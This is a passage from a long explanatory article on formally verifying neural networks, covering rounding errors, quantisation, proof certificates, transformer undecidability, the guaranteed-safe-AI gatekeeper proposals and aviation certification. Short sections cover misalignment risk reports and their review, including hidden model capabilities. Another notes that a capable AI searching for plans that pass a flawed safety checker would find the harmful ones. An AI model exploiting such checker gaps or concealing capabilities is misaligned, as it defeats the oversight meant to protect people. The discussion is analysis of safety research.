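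| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The network for the 62-class task has the same design as the one for colour photographs but loses far fewer certificates, so network size does not explain the loss. Murray attributes it to the photographs' many more input values, which make the rounding bound large compared with the small changes the certificate has to cover.

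The older tool ERAN also accounts for rounding in the network, but it adds an allowance for every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up quickly. Murray compared the two methods on the five image tasks, counting inputs that were both certified and correctly classified. ERAN kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic total on the digits, but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four tasks, even in a version that Murray adjusted to undercount rounding. Murray's method kept at least 98.3% on four tasks and 76.6% on the colour photographs.

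In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified anything. The first layer of the photograph classifier adds up 3,072 products, each with a relative error of up to 1 in 2,048, so the worst-case error can be larger than the numbers themselves. The method, which works well when rounding errors are small, therefore fails when they are most likely to matter. It also excludes networks that use tanh or sigmoid, such as the racing car's controllers, because computing those functions adds its own rounding errors. The theory also does not cover hardware that combines several operations into one or departs from the standard rules.

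### Verifying the exact bits

A more direct approach is to verify the calculation exactly as the device performs it. This is especially relevant for quantised networks, which save memory and power by using numbers of only a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which is designed for 8-bit networks.

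Coarse rounding can break even a property that holds comfortably. Take the two-ReLU network again:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose a crude chip stores only whole numbers and rounds down, so the bias of −0.5 becomes −1. At x = 1 the second ReLU now gives 0 instead of 0.5, so y is 1 instead of 0. The property y ≤ 0.6, which a verifier can prove for the original network, is false on this chip.

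Quantisation also makes the usual methods less effective. An ordinary ReLU can be split into two cases, each of them linear, but in a quantised network it becomes a step function, with up to 256 steps for an 8-bit output. Linear programming helps little with so many steps, so verifiers instead use logic solvers that work on individual bits.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks can also be harder in theory. Verifying real-number ReLU networks is NP-complete, whereas verifying quantised networks with bit-level properties is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

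The proof by Henzinger and colleagues starts from logical formulas that mix "for every" and "there is", such as "for every a there is a b that differs from a", where a and b are 0 or 1. Showing that this formula is true requires listing a value of b for each a, which takes two bits. With k "for every" variables, the list can need 2ᵏ bits. They let the network use numbers that long, so a single number can hold the whole list. Writing down the width 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits, so the question stays short, but a counterexample may be far too long to write down. For k = 100, it could have about 10³⁰ bits.

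No real chip uses such numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that the extra hardness arises only when the property concerns individual bits and the number width is part of the question instead of being fixed by the stored network. If the network is already in its final format, verification is NP-complete for both linear and bit-level properties, and for linear properties it remains so even when the width is part of the question. The PSPACE result is correct, but it does not explain why tools have trouble with 8-bit networks, and the staircases are a better explanation.

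Existing tools are still weak. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and knew the right answer for nearly all of them in advance. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools were right in 11% of cases on average, wrong in 3%, and undecided in the rest. CBMC got the most right, 371, but reported 121 violations that do not exist. PeSCo reported ten unsafe programs as safe, which is a more dangerous error. ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong.

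Whole networks were the hardest. Of the 331 programs based on networks of at most a few hundred neurons from the neural network verification competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC got 231 of the 912 programs right but ten wrong, and the 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong.

### Fixing the hardware and software

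If every device performed the same operations in the same order, a network would at least have only one possible output for each input. *TAO* (2025) describes software libraries that always compute the same way, and training systems that record rounding decisions so that a different graphics processor can repeat them. Both slow computation and take considerable engineering work. A tool called FPRev can work out the order in which existing hardware and software add numbers.

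Fixing the order makes the result repeatable but not exact. A computer that always adds first will get 0 for the example sum every time. The verifier still has to model that order and precision, or use an error bound that covers them. The proof then applies only to that combination of chip and software, so an update that changes the order of additions requires a new proof.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

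Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and their bugs and rounding errors can produce false proofs. Proving a whole verifier correct is usually impractical. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that the verifier instead output a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check, so that only the checker has to be trustworthy.

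For a linear problem, the certificate can be a short list of multipliers. Take the half of the two-ReLU example where x lies between 0 and 1, so that y = x − 2h₂. A counterexample to y ≤ 0.6 would have to satisfy all three of these conditions:

x − 2h₂ ≥ 0.6

h₂ − x ≥ −0.5

h₂ ≥ 0

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists in this half. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1. A solver may need a long search to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general conditions: no multiplier is negative, all the variables cancel, and the inequality that remains is false. When the verifier has split the problem, the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input domain.

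Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids these errors by storing the multipliers as exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for network verification that is itself formally verified, but languages such as Vehicle do not yet include one. The vancomycin proof therefore still assumes that Marabou's result is correct.

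Certificates can become very large because they record every case in the search. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove facts that the verifier derived but did not need. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer.

A certificate shows that the verifier's result follows from the equations it was given, which does not solve the problem that Szász and colleagues identified. If those equations describe exact addition, a correct certificate can prove that the example sum is 1 while the deployed computer outputs 0. The false certificates that Murray found came from a formally verified program that made no rounding errors. Covering both problems requires a certificate for the stricter property, y ≤ 0.6 − e, and a proof that e bounds the rounding error on the deployed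 hardware. Murray has a computer-checked proof of the rounding theory, but the program that applies it is unverified Python code.

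## Large language models and proposals to prove AI safe in the world

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes all the tokens so far as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A verifier needs equations for the model, a bounded input domain and a property written as a formula, and all three are hard to provide for a large language model.

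### Billions of products instead of 300 ReLUs

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. For each token it reads, it evaluates about 4.7 million activation functions, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. GPT-3's activation functions are smooth curves, which a verifier can enclose between straight lines, as it does for tanh.

Attention is harder to enclose. It is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and it determines how much each token draws on the others. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the calculation for the token at position i is

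sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ

wᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢ₁) + e^(sᵢ₂) + …)

rᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + …

The layer computes the vectors q, k and v from the tokens using fixed matrices. Both q and k depend on the input, so each score s is a sum of products of unknowns, like the power in an alternating-current line. The second formula, softmax, uses exponentials and a division to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. The third multiplies unknowns again. A mixed-integer linear program can't express any of these three formulas exactly. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers applies them 96 times in parallel, so an input of 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 accepts, produces about 19 billion scores across all the layers.

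Simple bounds on attention are very loose. Suppose a token attends to two others whose values are both 10, and each score lies between −1 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the result is always 10. But each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets a result between 2.4 and 17.6, and uses that range as the input to the next layer.

Researchers have proved properties of much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues (2020) studied models of up to three layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They proved that the classification stays the same if the vectors representing one or two words move by a small amount. Bonaert and colleagues (2021) handled models with 12 layers and computed tighter bounds, partly by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. They also proved that some classifications stay the same whichever words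 are replaced with listed synonyms. Gross and colleagues (2024) proved a minimum accuracy over all inputs for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Knowing how the model worked made the proofs shorter, but small errors with no evident pattern added up and loosened the accuracy bounds.

### Inputs without a neighbourhood and harm without a formula

For an image classifier, the input domain is usually every picture within a small distance of a given one, because tiny changes in brightness don't change what the picture shows. Text has no comparable distance. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" differ by one word but give opposite instructions. A French translation shares almost no words with the original but means the same thing.

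Shi and colleagues let a word's vector vary continuously, but most points near it correspond to no word at all. Synonym lists are more realistic, but a 20-word sentence with four alternatives for each word has about 95 trillion versions. These lists also cover only the rewordings someone thought of, and a person trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot can write anything. A useful safety property would therefore have to hold for every possible text. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 9,600 digits.

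Specifying the property to verify is also a problem for models that generate text, as Dolcetti and colleagues observed. The condition "the output never contains the word *sarin*" can be written as a formula, but a model could meet it while explaining how to make the nerve agent under another name, and a history lesson that used the word would violate it. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

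A second learned model could score each answer for harm, and the property to prove could be that the score always stays below a threshold. This property could be written as a formula, but the proof would rely on the second model scoring harm correctly, as the taxiing proofs relied on a learned image generator.

### When no algorithm can always decide

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so an algorithm exists, even if it is slow. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) showed that no algorithm exists for some transformers. They studied encoders, which read a whole text and return a single output, and the problem of deciding whether any text makes a given encoder output 1, meaning that it accepts the text.

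Many verification questions are about whether a counterexample exists. Suppose an encoder should accept only messages in which every key is followed by a permitted value. A verifier can search for a message that breaks this rule but is still accepted by the encoder. If no such message exists, the property holds.

Sälzer and colleagues proved the question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, for encoders that meet these conditions:

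- The text can have any length.
- The position code, which records where each token stands, includes the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.
- A small ReLU network can process each score.
- Attention uses "hardmax", which gives equal weight to the tokens with the highest score and none to the rest.

The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a transformer. The puzzle has one tile in the first row, two in the next and so on, with rules for which tiles may be neighbours. Each row can represent one moment in the run of a computer program, and a special tile appears only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether some valid arrangement reaches that tile could also determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. The transformer reads the arrangement as a string of tiles and accepts it only if all neighbouring tiles follow the rules. The position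 codes let attention find the tile in the row below.

The result changes with the limits on length and precision:

| Texts and numbers allowed | Can an algorithm always decide? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, exact numbers | No | – |
| Any length, with slightly more digits for longer texts | No | – |
| Up to a stated maximum length | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, numbers of fixed width, position codes that repeat | Yes | In NEXPTIME |
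| Any length, numbers of fixed width, any position codes | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard |

Allowing slightly more bits for longer texts is enough to make the problem undecidable, because numbering positions takes few bits (twenty can number a million tokens). If the number of bits is fixed, the position codes must eventually repeat, so attention can't always find a particular tile in a long string.

With a maximum length, the difficulty depends on how the maximum is written. In ordinary digits, "1,000,000" takes only seven, so the text can be exponentially longer than the number that limits it. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. If the maximum is instead written as one mark for each permitted token, the problem is NP-complete. The time hierarchy theorem proves, without relying on any unproved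 conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXPTIME-complete problems.

A deployed chatbot has a maximum input length and uses fixed-width numbers, so questions about it are decidable in principle. The undecidability result doesn't rule out a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Sälzer and colleagues note that the existing methods for transformers are all incomplete and that many are not even sound. The practical obstacles are the size of the search and the lack of a property to prove.

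### Checking the plan instead of the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a way around the first of these obstacles. Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, is a co-author. The proposal has three parts:

- A **world model**, their term for a system model, describes how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** is a formula for which effects are acceptable.
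- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof can apply to a single output or plan, in which case nobody has to encode the network that produced it. Take the invented vancomycin patient from the drug-dosing example, with a limit of 20 milligrams per litre and K = 0.0155. If the concentration is 8 and a large language model recommends 900 milligrams, the check is

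8 + 0.0155 × 900 = 21.95

This is above 20, so a device would reject the dose. The largest dose it would permit is 774 milligrams. The check takes one multiplication and one addition, however large the language model is. A plan with many steps needs a longer proof, but the AI can write that proof too, because a small program can check it.

The guarantee can also cap the probability of harm. Suppose the world model assigns a 95% probability to the normal clearance rate in the vancomycin example and 5% to the slow one. The first dose of 1,292 milligrams then has a 5% chance of breaking the limit, and a checker that allows at most a 1% chance would reject it. This handles uncertainty about the clearance rate if someone included the slow rate in the model and gave it a reasonable probability.

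The approach suits tasks that end in a definite action, such as giving a dose or changing a generator setting. In an ordinary conversation, the text is the action, so a checker would need a world model that includes the reader.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses a world model to check actions proposed by other AI systems. From 2024, ARIA funded research on mathematical languages for world models and specifications, and on tools for writing and checking them. It also sought trial applications in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Engineers already have equations for grids, though the grid cases show that verification using these equations can still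 be hard to complete.

### The DNA synthesis machine

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such methods won't give strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI in the near future. One of his main examples is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal for a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful.

Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single very simple cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. The prediction would also need detailed measurements of the body at the start. The data from mapping about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

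Even with a correct proof, a buyer would not know whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, because the real machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Finding out would require repeated inspections with access to the complete design. The same problem arises for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, because users can't see which model is answering them.

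Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software. Engineers used it to check code for the *Perseverance* rover's landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the atmosphere or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

The philosopher James Fetzer made the underlying argument in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), long before anyone applied it to neural networks. One can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. A proof about the running program needs premises about how the machine behaves, which only observation can support. The conclusion is therefore at best *relative*, meaning that the program does what the theorem states if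 the machine behaves as described. Fetzer's critics replied that verification researchers had never claimed more than this.

### Which objections the replies meet

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer that a DNA machine can be verified without modeling the body's trillions of cells or measuring a patient, because the specification can be much narrower. It could require, for example, that the machine never produce DNA in which any stretch of 50 letters matches a list of dangerous sequences. Software can make that comparison, and a proof about the software is realistic. But the proof wouldn't show that the machine causes no harm, because a newly designed virus might match nothing on the list, and someone could make pieces shorter than 50 letters and join them later.

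Another reply is that the world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything the real system might do, just as a relaxation includes everything a ReLU can do. This works when the possibilities are limited and it is clear which direction is dangerous. For vancomycin, a designer can assume the slowest plausible clearance, although patients who clear the drug faster would then be underdosed. It does not work for people reading a chatbot's answers, because a model that included every possible reaction would include a harmful reaction to almost any text, and the checker would have to block nearly everything.

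Defenders also accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model, and they propose to test the model and monitor it during operation. In doing so, they concede Fetzer's point and Dickson's. The proposal is still useful if people can get better evidence about the world model than about the AI itself. They can for the equations of an electricity grid, because engineers have tested them for over a century. But a model that only seems reasonable may still fail, as the racing car's scanner formula did when the car drove past reflective surfaces.

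Errors in the world model are more dangerous when the AI is capable, because it searches for plans that pass the check. If an error makes some harmful plans appear both safe and effective, a thorough search is likely to find them. The vancomycin network that always gave the largest permitted dose is a simple example. Random errors in a less capable system would not concentrate on the model's weak points.

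To ensure that the machine in use is the one described in the proof, Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. Nothing in mathematics rules this out, but people would still have to trust whoever built and inspected the hardware, so the proof loses much of its appeal as something anyone can check independently.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but thought the harder work of describing the world would require an AI far beyond human level. By late 2026, AI agents had made rapid progress in finding proofs.

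### Six million lines of proof in four weeks

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri) announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the protocol's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker confirms every step. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), named after the system that ran the agents, reports that the work took four weeks and produced over six million lines.

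Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main steps:

1. Researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different roles.
2. Agents described in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory work, and how Linux runs a program.
3. Researchers and agents wrote specifications for the cryptography. The proofs about the protocol's design came to 1.2 million lines.
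4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that the compiled program matches the specifications.
5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of the code for people to review.

One of the properties is that messages stay protected before and after someone temporarily compromises a device. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure, ETV Bharat reports.

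Lean checks the proofs, but it can't check whether the specifications describe what users need or whether the processor description is right. Libnanews' *Signal* puts this trusted part at about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. Human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers said most of their effort went into specifications, and that once proofs become easy to produce, the hard question is what to prove.

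EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the theorem covers a test version that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole Signal library. The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic operations work as described. It also doesn't cover the rest of the app, where malicious code could copy messages before encryption. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* adds that Google DeepMind has not disclosed the cost and that earlier verification work on Signal gave the team a head start. Four weeks is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long it would take to verify software that nobody has started to verify.

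Other projects also show a fall in the labour of proving:

- The first verified C compiler, CompCert, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved it to Lean in six weeks, although translating an existing proof is easier than inventing one.
- Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that one AI-assisted proof about the programming language Move took 27 working days, against an estimate of five to six months without AI.
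- In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents write the proofs about cryptographic code and Lean checks them, so users don't have to trust the AI.

Writing and reviewing specifications still takes a lot of human work. The cryptography company Succinct found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of its human labour went into statements and definitions, because no proof can guarantee that a formal statement matches what its writer meant. A full cryptographic protocol can require people to check a thousand lines of Lean. Xataka reports that Chaudhuri warned that an AI that also wrote the specifications would be taking an exam it had written itself.

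### What cheap proofs do not provide

Software is well suited to verification. The compiled program is a complete list of instructions, and the processor's manufacturer publishes what each one should do. Agents could turn this documentation into Lean. No such manual exists for the immune system or for how people react to a chatbot. The Signal result therefore supports Dickson's expectation that AI would help with proofs, but provides little evidence on whether AI can write reliable world models.

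Making proofs easier to produce still makes some of the narrower proposals more realistic. Agents could verify the software that compares DNA orders with a list, or the gatekeeper program that checks a dose. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is already working with Signal and Lean FRO on a separate project to verify the Signal protocol and its source code.

The same methods could also verify the program that runs a large language model. They might prove that it multiplies the right matrices in the right order and handles rounding as specified, so that the network running on the chip matches the one in the equations. But this would prove only that the program computes the function defined by the trained weights. The proof would still hold if those weights led the model to give dangerous advice.

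### Risk reports in place of proofs

Developers of large language models publish arguments that the risk from their models is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to support its conclusion about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The evidence includes tests, experience with earlier models and monitoring of the models in use.

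The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that argument in October 2026, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic therefore needs new evidence for each more capable model.

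## Aviation certification: what counts as evidence when there is no proof

Aviation authorities have long had to judge safety arguments that stop short of a complete proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve aircraft software based mainly on documented development, reviews and tests. This approach suits trained networks poorly, and both authorities are still working out what evidence to accept instead.

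### What an authority certifies

Aviation authorities approve aircraft and equipment for a stated use, not algorithms in isolation. The developer first works out what would happen if each function failed. The worst effect sets the function's design assurance level, and higher levels need more evidence. The levels run from A, the highest, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to D, where it would have only a minor effect.

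For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from tracing requirements into code. Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An engineer can point to the lines that compare the altitude with 500 and check the gear, and to a test for each combination. The engineer also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test reaches some branch, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement covers. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers check how the software handles equipment failures, invalid inputs and poor sensor data.

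No single weight in a trained network corresponds to a requirement, because each output depends on most of the weights. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, therefore calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to networks. Coverage does not help either, because the program that runs a network is a loop of multiplications and additions, and any input executes all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage.

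EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", which requires the applicant to show that the training data represent the conditions of use, that the network performs well on new data and under small disturbances, and that converting it for the aircraft's computer, which can introduce rounding errors, does not degrade it. Formal proof could supply some of this evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, already allows applicants to use proof for ordinary software.

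### ForMuLA: a network that predicts when a bearing will fail

In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace completed a joint project on using proofs in this way. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the test case, a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews would use the estimate to plan maintenance. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) explains how they verified the network. The network reads a window of recent condition indicators, numbers that tend to change as a bearing wears.

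The natural requirement is that the estimate be close to the true remaining life. A verifier can't check this, because nobody has a formula for the true remaining life. Two bearings with the same readings can fail at different times, depending on their future loads, their lubrication and tiny flaws in the metal. Kirov and colleagues instead formalised requirements that any sensible estimate should meet, including stability and monotonicity. Around one set of readings x₀, these can take the form

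stability: |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ  for every x within ε of x₀

monotonicity: f(x) ≤ f(x₀)  for every x in a given range that shows more wear than x₀

If the network predicts 200 hours for x₀ and δ is 10, small sensor errors must leave the estimate between 190 and 210 hours, and readings that show more wear must not raise it above 200. Since the prediction f(x₀) is a known number, both conditions are linear in the network's output.

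These two properties are weak substitutes for a model of wear. A network that predicted 200 hours for every bearing would satisfy both, so engineers still need records of real failures to show that the estimates are accurate. But checking the properties can expose faults that don't show up in average accuracy, as a similar check did for the glucose networks that had learned the effect of insulin backwards.

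Ideally the proof would cover every possible window of readings. Kirov and colleagues reduced this to separate checks around the points of the test dataset, so there is no proof for a bearing whose readings fall between the checked regions. They left it to later work to show how well these local checks represent the whole input domain.

For each property, abstract interpretation (a family of methods that includes interval arithmetic) first computed safe bounds and proved what it could. A simulation-based search then looked for counterexamples.

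EASA names scalability as the remaining challenge, especially for networks with many inputs. A longer window is harder to verify because the input to each neuron can vary more. Suppose every weight into a neuron has size 0.1 and every reading may vary by 0.05. With 20 readings, the neuron's input can move by at most 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 in either direction. With 400 readings, it can move by 2. A ReLU whose input is normally 0.5 is therefore stable with 20 readings but unstable with 400, and unstable ReLUs slow the verifier down.

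### MLEAP: three aviation tasks

In May 2022, almost a year before the ForMuLA report came out, EASA launched a broader study with Airbus Protect, the French laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. EASA's *MLEAP*, the summary of their final report from May 2024, covers three tasks:

- **Collision avoidance:** networks that have to reproduce the ACAS Xu lookup tables.
- **Speech recognition:** a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, including those spoken with French and Chinese accents, with at most 10% of words wrong.
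- **Visual inspection:** a system that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.

The consortium rated three kinds of method in advance. The table shows its ratings for formal methods and for statistical testing. It rated the third kind, which relies on field trials and expert judgement, as weaker evidence on most questions and suggested reserving it for less critical uses.

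| Question | Formal methods | Statistical testing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trained network react smoothly to small input changes? | Suitable | Suitable |
| Does the training process give consistent results? | Not suitable, because the training program is too large | Suitable |
| Are the errors biased, or do they vary widely? | Poorly suited | Suitable |
| Which inputs determine the output? | Suitable, with expert judgement | Not suitable |
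| Can the system reach a given state? | Suitable | Not suitable |
| How does the network handle rare, extreme cases? | Usable alongside testing | Suitable |
| Does the method work on large networks? | Only locally | Yes, by sampling |

Most of the properties that current tools can prove apply only near one input. A proof for the whole domain is possible only when a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, whose networks have five each. ACAS Xu also has a lookup table that defines the right answer. For the other two tasks, speech transcription and dent detection, a proof could show that a little added noise does not change the transcript of one particular recording, or that slightly different brightness does not hide one particular dent. It could not show that the system finds dents in general, because no formula separates a picture of a dent from a picture of a shadow.

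The consortium also tried generalisation bounds, which are statistical limits on how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. These bounds gave precise figures for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep networks. For example, a bound that permits an error rate of 100% is true of every network, so it can't support a decision. Checking whether the data covered the conditions of use helped for tables and images but not for speech.

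The consortium recommends combining methods to cover as much of the input domain as possible. To do that, engineers need to know exactly which parts have a proof.

### How to record an unknown result

Suppose engineers check the stability of a network around 1,000 test points. The verifier proves the property at 700, finds counterexamples at 50 and runs out of time at 250. The property therefore holds at somewhere between 700 and 950 of the points, or 70% to 95%. If the engineers leave out the timeouts, they can report that the network passed 700 of 750 checks, or 93%, even though the true share may be as low as 70%.

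A pass rate that excludes timeouts can also rise when the verifier does less work. With a much shorter time limit, the same tool might prove the 300 easiest cases, find no counterexamples and time out on the rest, giving a pass rate of 100%. The cases that time out are often those where the property only just holds or only just fails, which are the ones an authority most needs to know about.

An unknown result means the verifier neither proved nor refuted the property, so recording it as a failure would send engineers looking for a defect that may not exist. Of the five ACAS Xu queries that timed out in 2017, later tools proved four and refuted one. For certification, an unknown result should count as an absence of evidence. The applicant can't claim the property for that part of the domain and has to cover it by other means.

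A useful record of a verification attempt includes the property, the input domain, the verifier and its version, the hardware and the time limit, so that someone can repeat the query with a better tool. It also includes the tightest bound reached. If the requirement is y ≤ 0.6 and the verifier proved y ≤ 0.61, the network is close to passing, and a slightly weaker requirement may be good enough. A best bound of 40 would give almost no information. If the verifier proved some branches before it stopped, the record should list them, because the applicant may be able to limit operation to that part of the domain.

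Even a complete set of local proofs gives a percentage of test points, not a percentage of flights. If most of the 1,000 points come from cruise at high altitude, the model could have a 99% pass rate and still fail at every point recorded during landing.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA began with general guidance and is now turning it into rules. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning is not binding, but EASA can apply it to an individual project through a document called a certification review item. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable ways to meet the paper's objectives. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026).

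EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific authorities in September that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. Its list of evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and control of the training data, but it does not require proof. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026 and EASA had not answered the comments as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

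The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents in mid-2027. The first release will cover only levels C and D because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. According to Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, developers must show that a trained network has no unintended behaviour by examining its generalisation, stability and robustness. For simple networks, Cofer lists formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing as ways to do this.

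The FAA has no detailed rules for machine learning. It settles each case with the applicant through an "issue paper", which records what evidence the FAA will accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about the draft ED-324 because it concentrates on how developers build a network, while the FAA wants evidence about the network they install. The FAA has named six characteristics to measure, including the expected error and the sensitivity of the output to small input changes. A proof of stability would be direct evidence of low sensitivity, so the FAA's approach allows formal methods but does not require them.

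Outside aviation, ISO/IEC (2025) has drafted a general technical specification, TS 42119-3, on verifying and validating AI systems. It covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The draft went back to committee in October 2025 and was still unpublished in April 2026.

| Document or authority | Status | Role of proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance in use since 2024, not binding | Optional; EASA is exploring it as a means of compliance |
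| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed; comments closed in March 2026 | Not on EASA's list of required evidence |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned | Undecided |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft for levels C and D | Optional, going by Cofer's 2023 outline |
| FAA | Case-by-case issue papers | Optional; acceptable if the FAA agrees |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Unpublished draft | One of several methods described |

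These limits depend on how critical a function is, regardless of how much an applicant can prove about it. The first release of ED-324 gives no guidance for a level A network, even a small one with a complete proof.

### Why testing cannot replace proof at level A

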